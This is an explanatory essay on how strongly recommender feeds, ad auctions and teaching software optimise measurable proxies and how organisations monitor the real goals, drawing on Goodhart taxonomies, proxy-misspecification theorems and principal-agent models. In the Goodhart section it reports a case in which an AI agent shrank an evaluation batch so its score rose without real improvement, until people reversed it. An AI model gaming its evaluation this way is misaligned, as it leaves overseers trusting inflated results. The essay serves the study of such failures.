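# Optimisation strength and goal monitoring in organisations that run recommender systems, ad auctions and teaching software

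## Proxies, goals and what it takes to monitor them

Recommender feeds, online advertising auctions and teaching software each choose what a person will see next, such as a video, an advertisement or an exercise. They base this choice on numbers that a computer can collect quickly and in bulk. The organisations that run these systems, and the people who use them, usually want something that is slower and harder to measure. Researchers in economics, social science and machine learning have written extensively about what happens when an organisation optimises strongly for the numbers that are quick to collect.

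Software on a short-video feed records every click and every second of watch time, but the operator has to ask users whether the viewing was worthwhile. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, puts the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under the playing video. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Each answer also concerns only the video on the screen. It takes longer to find out whether an evening on the feed was time well spent.

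### The basic terms

The goal is what the organisation or its users want the system to achieve, such as worthwhile viewing, real extra sales or lasting learning. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the system works to increase in place of the goal. The optimiser is the system and the team that tunes it, which together search for whatever raises the proxy.

Optimisation strength is how far and how fast the optimiser moves behaviour away from where it started. An organisation can measure it by counting candidates searched or changes shipped. Researchers who train a language model against a reward model (a model trained on human judgements that serves as the proxy) often use KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how much the trained model's outputs differ from those of the model it started from. Strength is separate from the quality of the proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated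 Research Systems* (2026) notes that two automated research systems can share the same evaluator and still differ in how aggressively they search against it.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which further increases in the proxy lower the goal. Not every proxy reaches this stage. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives examples in which maximising the proxy leaves people better off than when they began, and one in which it also maximises the goal.

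Monitoring means measuring the goal separately from the proxy, comparing the two, and being able to change or stop the optimiser as a result. Monitoring capacity is how often, how accurately and with what authority an organisation can do this.

### Three systems, and whose goals they serve

| System | Proxy | Intended goal | Whose goal it is | Delay before the goal can be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
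| Recommender feed | Clicks, watch time | Worthwhile viewing | The viewer's | Moments for a one-question survey, days or weeks for return visits |
| Ad auction | Predicted clicks or conversions | Sales that the ad caused | The advertiser's | However long a lift test runs |
| Mastery-based teaching software | Estimated mastery of a skill | Lasting learning | The pupil's and the school's | Until a later test, and years for effects on working life |

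An ad auction ranks bids partly by how likely the viewer is to respond. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a portfolio of dozens of ranking models at Meta, each with its own objective, such as clicks, conversions or views. A conversion is an action, often a purchase, that the platform credits to the ad. Because the customer might have bought anyway, advertisers run lift tests, which are randomised experiments that measure the sales an ad caused.

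Teaching software uses a pupil's answers to estimate the probability that the pupil knows a skill, and moves on once that probability passes a mastery threshold. The results schools want from learning come later. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the aims of education, and notes that such aims are long-term, hard to measure and often in conflict.

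In all three systems, some gaps between proxy and goal come from conflicts of this kind rather than from poor measurement. A viewer may want to watch good videos for an hour and then go to bed, while the operator earns more if they watch for a second hour. An advertiser wants extra sales, but the platform can also profit from being credited with sales that would have happened anyway. The person seeing the ad has other interests. Engineers' own descriptions can also shift between goals. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI agents that redesign ranking models at YouTube, gives the ultimate aim as long-term user satisfaction in one place and "north star business metrics" in another. These aims may overlap a great deal, but that can't be assumed.

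Observers can tell a conflict of interest from a measurement failure by watching what the operator does after it sees the gap between the proxy and the goal. An operator that lacked information will change the system, but one that profits from the proxy may leave it running, and better surveys will not fix that.

### Measuring, comparing and acting

Monitoring has three parts, and an organisation can be good at two of them and still fail.

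The most obvious way to fall short in monitoring a goal is to measure it poorly. In a January post on Facebook Reels, its short-video product, Meta (2026) describes asking a random selection of viewers how well a video matched their interests. According to their answers, only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules for inferring interests were correct. A model trained on the survey answers raised this share, known as precision, to 63.2%.

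That improvement makes monitoring harder, because survey answers become part of the proxy once engineers train a system on them. Meta reports that high survey ratings rose by 5.4% after it added the new model to ranking. But the model had learned to predict answers to the same sort of question, so the rise is weaker evidence than a rise on a question kept out of training would be. The same applies to the surveys that ask Facebook users whether a post was "worth your time", since Meta uses the replies to predict what else people will find worthwhile. Meta also reports better retention on Reels, which is a separate measurement but is closer to the operator's goal than to the viewer's.

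A team can measure its goal correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about its proxy if it leaves out an important control. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which kinds of behaviour precede a lasting return by people who had rarely used a service. Several shallow signals, including clicks on Pins, at first appeared to be positively associated with such a return, but the association turned negative after the researchers controlled for how much content each person had been shown. The association for saves stayed positive.

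*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models trained on legal reasoning, uses two measures to compare proxy and true reward. The first is their correlation over a moving window. A value close to 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. The second, the "regret gap", is the gain in proxy reward since the start of training minus the rescaled gain in true reward. The method sets the scale using the first tenth of training, when it assumes that the two rise in step. Laboratories can arrange such a starting period, but a company that begins to monitor a ten-year-old feed has probably missed it.

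An organisation's ability to act on what it monitors depends on who has the authority to stop what. In the YouTube system, software agents pick candidates, run live experiments and shut down the weak ones, while people supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end. The agents' instructions also contain guardrail metrics, which are measurements that must not get worse when a change ships. In one example, a metric may rise by no more than 1%. A revenue guardrail instead limits the monitors by capping how much revenue a safety or enforcement team may cost the company, so a team can prove that a problem exists and still lack permission to fix it.

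### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to steer the economy. Most people know the idea in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which call for different kinds of monitoring.

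An ad auction that favours the highest predicted response will pick good ads, but also ads whose response the model has overestimated. In this *regressional* mechanism, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), when an optimiser picks the best of N candidates, the gain in the proxy grows roughly as √(2 ln N), while the real share of that gain stays at the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.7, about half the apparent gain is real. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes the gain about 40% larger but leaves the real share at half. The goal therefore still rises, but by less than the operator expected. Measuring the winners again will reveal the shortfall, provided the new errors are independent of those in the first measurement.

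Teaching software gives a simple example of the *causal* mechanism. Pupils who know a skill answer more questions correctly, so correct answers are a fair sign of knowledge. If designers then add hints to increase correct answers, estimated mastery rises, but knowledge may not. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from Google, where an AI agent was redesigning a recommender model. The model's score depended on picking the right item out of a batch. In one session the agent cut the batch from about 8,000 items to about 1,000, which left fewer wrong items to confuse with the right one, so the score rose without any improvement in the model. People noticed and reversed the change. Past correlations don't protect against this, because the correlation was genuine until somebody intervened. A randomised experiment catches it by measuring the goal outside the system,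 such as with a lift test for an ad or a test without hints for a pupil.

Under the *extremal* mechanism, the relationship between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it. Among people who watch for half an hour a day, those who watch slightly longer may well be enjoying themselves more. We can't infer from their data whether the same is true at five hours a day, and a strong optimiser may push some viewers there. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes: a simplified model that fitted the familiar cases, and a real change in how things work past some boundary. Averages over all users can hide either one, so the operator has to deliberately survey the heaviest users and examine the highest-scoring items. It also helps to keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older or unoptimised version for a long time, to detect slow cumulative effects.

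In the *adversarial* mechanism, other people manipulate the metric. A publisher who learns that a feed rewards watch time can hold back the moment promised in a video's title until the last few seconds. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed in the 1970s that the more an indicator matters for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Monitors therefore need measurements that the publisher cannot prepare for. Manheim suggests secret metrics, random checks, combinations of metrics, and metrics chosen after the fact, but warns that secrecy damages trust and the sense of fair treatment. Detecting manipulation is of little use unless the monitors can demote or remove the account.

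*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be helpful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection is historically fair, but the regressional effect still belongs on an operator's list because it makes launches look better than they are.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the mechanisms appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Weak optimisation may show no sign of an extremal break that stronger optimisation will reach, so a reassuring pilot proves little about the full system. The ordering is a conceptual argument without measurements, and it fits advertising badly, because adversaries are present from the first day where there is money to be made. The warning about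 pilots still holds, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further for general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. If the same is true of a feed, a check before launch cannot replace repeated measurement afterwards.

### Why optimisation may outgrow monitoring

There are four plausible hypotheses for why the optimiser tends to get stronger while the checks lag behind, and they lead to different predictions.

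One obstacle to monitoring goals is that each observation is hard to get. Detecting a rise in satisfied answers from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 answers in each arm of an experiment, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power). At Kuaishou's response rate, that means at least 390 million views per arm. A very large platform can find that traffic for one important experiment but will struggle to find it for every candidate. Asking more often is not a simple remedy. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes a live-streaming service that shows its questionnaires only with a small probability, because frequent ones tire people and make them less willing to answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys among the unpaid volunteers who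 use a research news service. If the difficulty of getting observations is the main obstacle, organisations should monitor noticeably better where goal data are easy to collect.

Delay is different because money does not shorten it. Wang and colleagues say that meaningful feedback on user satisfaction takes days or weeks, while the software that searches using quick proxies runs every five minutes. By the time a slow result arrives, the team may have shipped several more changes and be unable to tell which one caused it. If delay is the problem, a good surrogate metric (a quick measurement that predicts a slow outcome) should close much of the gap.

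Automation has recently become easy to document. Wang and colleagues estimate that YouTube went from between one and ten experiments a week by hand to on the order of a hundred with agents. Pan and colleagues' agent completed 41 experiments in about two days. In ads, two Meta engineers, Lees and Martin Montull (2025), already spoke of thousands of concurrent experiments. Meta (2026) then announced in March that early users of its Ranking Engineer Agent had gone from proposing one model improvement to proposing five in the same time. People still give final approval, so each of them now has more to approve. Automation can also help with monitoring, and at YouTube an agent starts, follows and ends the live experiments. But it cannot shorten the wait to see whether users return next month. If the hypothesis is right, the gap will widen fastest where machines can score the proxy without waiting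 for people.

The last reason is credit. Gao and colleagues judge their ads agent by completed iterations per engineer-week, successful training runs, accepted proposals, the range of techniques tried and the accuracy of predictions on stored data. None of these measures counts sales that the ads caused. The paper is about an engineering tool, and the company may well test for caused sales elsewhere. Still, an engineer whose reputation depends on such measures has little reason to look for a result that would undo a launch. Cost, delay and automation explain cases where the organisation does not know about the gap or learns of it too late. Credit can keep an optimiser running even after staff have measured and reported the gap, but only internal records can show whether that has happened.

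## When a fixed proxy fails and how often it must be revised

If a check before launch cannot replace repeated measurement, the operator needs to know how soon to check again. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model that gives an answer under stated conditions. The proxy in the model is an incomplete list of what people want, and the main example is a content feed.

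### A proxy that leaves things out

The model describes the world by L attributes that a person values. A utility function, which represents the person's goal, combines them into one number that rises whenever any attribute rises. A resource constraint limits what is possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can change the world only through an optimiser. Because some attributes are too hard to specify or measure, the person gives the optimiser a proxy built from only J of the L attributes (J < L). The optimiser then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

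If this process settles down, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If some diversity of content remained, for example, the optimiser could remove a little of it to free resources for something in the proxy, such as revenue, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. This is harmless if the lowest possible value is tolerable.

The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising a fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, however low. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This usually follows from diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility or takes more resources. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designer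 chose and whatever route the optimiser takes. If the first condition fails, an optimiser can pursue at least one incomplete proxy forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Several of these conditions are doubtful for a real platform. A shared limit is plausible for a screen, where one video replaces another, but a team that starts far from the limit may improve both watch time and diversity for years. Utility may not rise with every attribute, since a feed can be too diverse for someone who came for one subject. The theorem also requires an optimiser that never stalls and a proxy that nobody changes, but platforms change their ranking objectives.

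The condition about a deep fall is probably the weakest. Viewers who dislike a feed enough can close it, and watch time then drops along with their satisfaction, so a proxy based on watch time begins to penalise further damage. This does little to limit harms that don't make people leave, such as lost sleep, or harms to people who never use the feed. The model also includes only one person's utility, so it can't represent a conflict between the operator and the viewer.

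### A feed in numbers

In the recommender example, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The feed starts in random or chronological order, which gives it high diversity and well-being.

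Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the result without giving starting values. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order above, and no attribute can go below zero. The squares add to 100 and utility is 16. Suppose also that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement quality equally, and lowers diversity and well-being equally. The state then depends only on an angle θ. Revenue and engagement quality are each √50 sin θ, diversity and well-being are each √50 cos θ, and utility simplifies to 20 sin(θ + 45°).

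| Angle | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility | Weeks at 1° a week | Weeks at 2° a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1° | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 37 | 18 |
| 81.9° | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 74 | 37 |
| 90° | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 82 | 41 |

For the first 37 degrees of movement, the incomplete proxy works well, and utility climbs to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, the proxy rises another 41% while utility falls 29%, ending below its starting value. Because the proxy rises throughout, an operator who watches only the proxy will not notice the turning point. Utility stops falling at 14.1 because the attributes cannot go below zero. It could become arbitrarily low only if the attributes could fall much further and letting them fall kept freeing resources under the constraint.

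Doubling the speed of the optimiser halves the time the operator has before it must do a review. At one degree a week, the operator has about 37 weeks before further optimisation does harm, and at two degrees a week, about 18. Starting from one degree a week, a team that ran ten times as many experiments, each moving the feed as far as before, would have less than four weeks. Ten times is the low end of the increase that YouTube's engineers estimate for their software agents.

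The loss from a fixed delay in measurement grows even faster. If the operator learns about the turning point ten weeks late, utility has already dropped by 0.3 points if the feed moves one degree a week, and by 1.2 points if it moves two. Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the loss because utility is nearly flat around its peak and then falls more and more steeply. This flatness also makes the turning point hard to find. A survey that can only detect a fall of at least one point will miss it until the feed is 18 degrees past the peak.

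### Revising the proxy in time

The model can also include a reviewer who returns at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. To choose a proxy, the reviewer calculates each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained by putting a little more of the shared resource into it. In the feed example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement quality. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.1. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being are more sensitive and belong in the proxy.

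Theorem 3 of the paper generalises this. If the reviewer builds the proxy from the J most sensitive attributes, then within some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficient increase in the proxy also increases utility. Proposition 4 uses this neighbourhood to determine how often reviews are needed. If the optimiser moves the state by at most ε per week and reviews happen every δ weeks, the state moves at most ε × δ between reviews. If everything within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood, utility improves in every period. The operator can therefore keep the guarantee by slowing the optimiser down or reviewing more often.

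The safe distance depends on the path the optimiser takes. Along the path in the table, the turning point is about 6.3 units from the start. If the optimiser instead raised only revenue and cut only diversity, that trade would stop being beneficial at (5, 1, 5, 7), about 4.5 units from the start. The reviewer doesn't know the path in advance, so they have to plan for the one with the shortest safe distance.

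The guarantee rests on strong assumptions, above all that the reviewer sees every attribute at every review. Somebody therefore has to measure well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because they could not measure it well. A company can do this with a careful survey every few months, even if it could never score each video that way in a fraction of a second. But the reviewer also has to see attributes that nobody thought to ask about, and has to see them without delay. If results arrive d weeks late, the state moves ε × (δ + d) before anyone corrects the course, and reviewing more often does not remove the part due to d.

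The reviewer must also be able to stop the optimiser completely and at once. A monitoring team under a revenue guardrail can't do this when the correction would lose more revenue than the guardrail allows. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, which depends on the utility function that nobody was able to write down.

"Efficient" is also an assumption. It means that the optimiser sacrifices diversity or well-being only when doing so increases something in the proxy. Without this assumption, an optimiser could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and switching it off immediately would give the best guaranteed result. The assumption seems generally reasonable for a ranking system, although bugs and careless changes do cause damage that benefits nobody.

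An operator could freeze the attributes that the proxy omits, much as guardrail metrics do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any increase in a suitably built proxy then also raises utility. In the worked example, however, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no spare resources, so utility stays at 16. Guardrails this strict prevent the fall to 14.1 but also the rise to 20.

Revision alone can also get stuck. At (1, 1, 1, 9.85) utility is only 12.85, but three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so Theorem 3 offers no guarantee for a proxy limited to two attributes. The paper's solution combines both methods. At each review, the proxy consists of the most and the least sensitive attribute, and all other attributes stay frozen. This converges on the best possible state, but only if the assumptions behind both methods hold.

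These reviews are still needed when each change is tested against a quick score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines programs that replace themselves whenever a new version solves more tasks before a timeout. It proves that every accepted replacement can raise this score while the number of tasks the program would solve without a timeout goes down, but it does not estimate how often this happens. The paper recommends a fixed, quick test for each round and an occasional one that allows more time. A feed team that approves each launch on a two-week experiment runs the same risk.

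### When the proxy is the goal plus an error

A proxy that includes everything that matters can still score some items wrongly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a proxy that equals the goal plus a random error, as in the regressional mechanism. Stronger optimisation means keeping a smaller top fraction of the candidates, ranked by proxy score. The effect on the goal depends on the tail of the error, which is how quickly large errors become rare. Errors that follow a bell curve have a light tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs. Errors that follow a power law have a heavy tail. Each doubling in size makes an error rarer by about the same factor, so a large catalogue will contain some enormous errors.

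Light-tailed error mainly wastes effort. If the goal and the error are independent and both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stronger, while its correlation with the proxy among the selected candidates falls very slowly towards zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves under similar assumptions that the goal can rise without limit.

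Heavy-tailed error can make strong selection harmful. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the selected candidates' average goal value rises as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply, then returns to the average of candidates picked at random. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further its score is likely to exceed the threshold. The worst candidates that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores.

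If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the proxy stays excellent at any strength of selection when the goal has the heavier tail, but eventually turns harmful when the error does. The harm can appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appears only when the optimiser selects about one candidate in four million, so a pilot that picked the best of a thousand videos would look fine. Random surveys would not help much either. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a type of video that makes up one view in four million would collect less than one answer in 40 billion views.

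A high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection under strong selection, because it mostly reflects ordinary cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails. A correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting no more narrowly than the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 no more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. For normal errors, their formula implies that at a correlation of 0.99 an optimiser could select about one candidate in 50 billion, far more narrowly than any real catalogue allows, before the proxy lost most of its value as a guide within the selected group. To judge how narrowly it can select, an organisation therefore needs to know how thick the tails of the error are as well as the correlation.

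They also simulate a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already watched. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test score and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, yet the algorithm with the best test score achieves a true satisfaction of only 986, when the best available is 56,539. Much of this gap comes from the formula for satisfaction, which rewards near-perfect matches enormously, so the numbers should not be applied to real feeds. The mechanism is more credible, because a team that tests algorithms on stored data cannot see how viewers will change in response to them.

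### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. That is implausible for a feed, since a misleading title produces both clicks and disappointment. Kwa and colleagues show how much this matters with an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad items, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, as selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected items approaches zero, the same as for random items, because middling items with large positive errors outscore the excellent ones.

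Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They find that if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as selection strengthens. They then construct a case in which low goal values occur with large, heavy-tailed errors, and strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. There the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the pattern with independent errors. The example is artificial, but it shows that lighter tails are not always safer. An operator needs to know which items have large errors as well as how large the errors get.

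Limiting KL divergence from the starting model, a common way to restrain an optimiser, doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an output with an extremely high proxy score. Its average score can then rise without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero and the goal barely changes. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser has not damaged the proxy. When they scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that laboratory experiments still find over-optimisation with such models because the error and the goal are not independent.

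Published evidence on the tails of platform metrics covers only part of the error. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) uses experimental data from two business units at Meta to address the noise in product experiments that makes launches look better than they are. Because repeating experiments on a large scale costs too much, the method shrinks each estimate towards what past experiments make plausible. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) shows a customer metric with a tail heavier than exponential, but notes that averages over millions of customers come close to a normal curve. This noise is therefore probably light-tailed and mostly wastes effort. Averaging over more viewers doesn't shrink the lasting difference between watch time and worthwhile viewing, and neither paper measures the tail of that difference.

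Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure this tail for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the goal. They recommend that developers stop optimising early and leave a safety margin. Feed operators can't write down the goal either, but surveys on the highest-scoring items give them a partial view of the tail, limited to the regions the optimiser has already reached.

### How much information a safe fixed objective needs

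An operator could try to avoid this by writing a much better objective at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about human preferences such an objective would have to contain. In their model, a designer fixes an objective that scores outcomes, and a highly capable optimiser then learns how its environment works and finds the best-scoring plan.

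Under this definition, performance is catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between two reference points. The higher one is a plan chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of human preferences, such as the output of an untrained neural network, which achieves little and does little harm. The lower one is a capable optimiser with an arbitrary objective, which does far worse because it rearranges the world to suit a purpose that nobody has.

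The minimum information is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is one divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where attainability is the average chance that a capable optimiser could bring an outcome about if it tried. The designer does not know in advance which safe outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to cover enough of them to include a possible one.

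The number of bits an objective needs depends heavily on attainability. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and the level for an arbitrary objective is 0.001 (including the paper's allowance for variation). The first factor is then about 4 bits. The objective needs at least 40 bits if attainability is one in ten, which is trivial, but at least 4 million if it is one in a million. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

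The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is false for human preferences. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and attainability then refers to groups of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the coding agent, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They assume this about the environment, and much of the support for the paper's pessimistic conclusions depends on it.

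Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure will do better than the uninformed starting point, however little information the designer can supply, provided that the available starting plans are not all equally good. Pressure here is the weight on the proxy relative to a penalty for KL divergence from those plans. In the worked feed example, utility is 16 with no optimisation, 20 with the right amount and 14.1 with too much. The theorem proves that a good level of pressure exists but gives no method for finding it.

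The information bound applies poorly to a feed. A ranking model is very likely to achieve a broad outcome such as "most viewers see videos that they later call worthwhile", and the bound shrinks to a few bits when an outcome is that attainable. A safe objective may still be hard to write, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the bound is no longer a reason to think it can't be done. Most feeds also lack the full knowledge of the environment that the theorem assumes, though software agents that redesign ranking models to improve long-term retention come somewhat closer to having it.

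A feed alone is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this sense. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy measure how bad an outcome is by where it falls between the value with no AI system and the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but far too little to approach the lower level. A feed that chooses among videos made by other people would have to undo most of what human activity has achieved to approach that level, and it is hard to see how ranking could do that. Its effects on health or politics could still be serious, and small losses add up over a billion viewers.

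Goldilocks' Law carries over much better, because it doesn't depend on rare outcomes or a superhuman optimiser. A feed operator can increase optimisation pressure in steps, measure the goal after each one and reverse the step if the goal has fallen. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such continual revision could keep a far more capable system safe. It is possible for a feed because the operator can usually restore last month's ranking model, although it can't undo the habits viewers have formed since.

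## Economic models of how much to spend on monitoring

A feed operator who raises optimisation pressure in steps has to pay for a measurement after each step. Economists study a similar choice as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, has an agent do a task but can base the agent's pay only on measurable results.

AI researchers have borrowed this framework. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with interpreting a reward model as an incomplete contract, one that leaves out part of what the parties care about. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the AI system as the agent and notes that the structure of its performance metric is unusually transparent.

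In a principal-agent model of a feed, the operator is the principal, the optimiser is the agent and the proxy is the measured result. Incentive strength, b, is the extra pay the agent receives for each extra unit of measured result. It corresponds roughly to optimisation strength, because the agent's behaviour in these models changes more as b rises.

### Several tasks, only some of them measured

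Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. The principal cannot reward an unmeasured task directly, so the only way to encourage it through pay is to weaken the reward for the measured one.

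Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 1 on the measured task and v on the unmeasured task, and that effort on either task raises the marginal cost of the other by half as much as it raises its own. If the first task is measured perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to b = 1 − v/2, where b is the pay per unit of effort on the measured task. The principal should pay the full value of that effort if the unmeasured task is worthless, half if the two tasks are equally valuable, and nothing if the unmeasured task is worth twice as much. If working on one task makes the other easier, the minus sign becomes a plus and the principal should pay more than the full value.

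They also describe a builder renovating a house, where finishing on time is measurable but attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can move effort freely between the two, a fixed wage is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from detail. This assumes that people do some work willingly and will divide it as asked, which is plausible for salaried engineers. The assumption doesn't hold for a ranking algorithm without an objective, so the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is a chronological feed.

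An employer can also restrict what the agent does, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more such restrictions where performance is hard to measure. Guardrail metrics are similar restrictions. Alternatively, the employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. This is a reason for a platform to have a separate team that measures the goal and has no launch targets. But the separation can't be complete, because each video on the screen affects both watch time and satisfaction.

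### A precise measure can reward the wrong actions

In 1992 the economist George Baker showed that strong incentives can do harm even when the agent is indifferent to risk. In his model, the harm depends on whether the actions that raise the measure most also raise the principal's value most. For example, watch time and satisfaction may respond very differently when a publisher holds back a video's ending, even if the two are closely correlated across existing videos.

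In *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, Autor (2003) works through an example of Baker's with two equally likely situations. In the first, a unit of effort raises the measure by 5 and the value by 10, and in the second it raises the measure by 10 and the value by 5. An agent paid on the measure therefore works harder in the second situation, where effort adds less value. The best incentive strength is still 0.8, even though the two responses are perfectly negatively correlated, because effort adds some value in both situations.

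Measuring effort as well would let the principal reward average effort and correct for the misleading signal separately. If effort costs the agent half its square, this raises the total gain from 20 to 31.25, so the principal should pay up to 11.25 for the second measurement. However, setting the correction requires knowing how the signal misleads.

*Distortion and Risk in Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) represents the actions' effects on the measure as one arrow and their effects on the goal as another, and uses the angle between the arrows to describe distortion. Suppose a feed can raise watch time in two ways. Each unit of better matching adds one unit to both watch time and the goal, while each unit of holding back endings adds one unit to watch time and nothing to the goal. Each action takes engineering time and screen space worth half the square of the amount used. An optimiser rewarded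 for watch time with strength b uses b units of each action, so the net gain is b − b².

The best strength is 0.5, with a net gain of 0.25. At strength 1, watch time rises twice as much, but the net gain is zero. An operator who could reward the goal directly would use only better matching and gain 0.5. If held-back endings harmed the goal as much as better matching helped it, no positive strength would be worthwhile. Watch time has no measurement error in this example, so measuring it more precisely would not help.

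### The monitoring intensity principle

According to the summary in *Incentive Pay* (MacKie-Mason, 2008), the textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) argues that, because risk is costly, a principal should spend more on monitoring when incentives are stronger.

Suppose an agent receives a fixed wage plus b times a measured result, where b is the strength of the incentive and the result contains random error with variance V. The variance of the agent's pay is then b²V. A risk-averse agent wants compensation for this uncertainty, which in the standard model is ½rb²V, where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Reducing V by one unit therefore saves ½rb². With r = 0.1, this is 0.05 when b = 1 and 0.2 when b = 2, so doubling the incentive strength quadruples the value of a small improvement in measurement.

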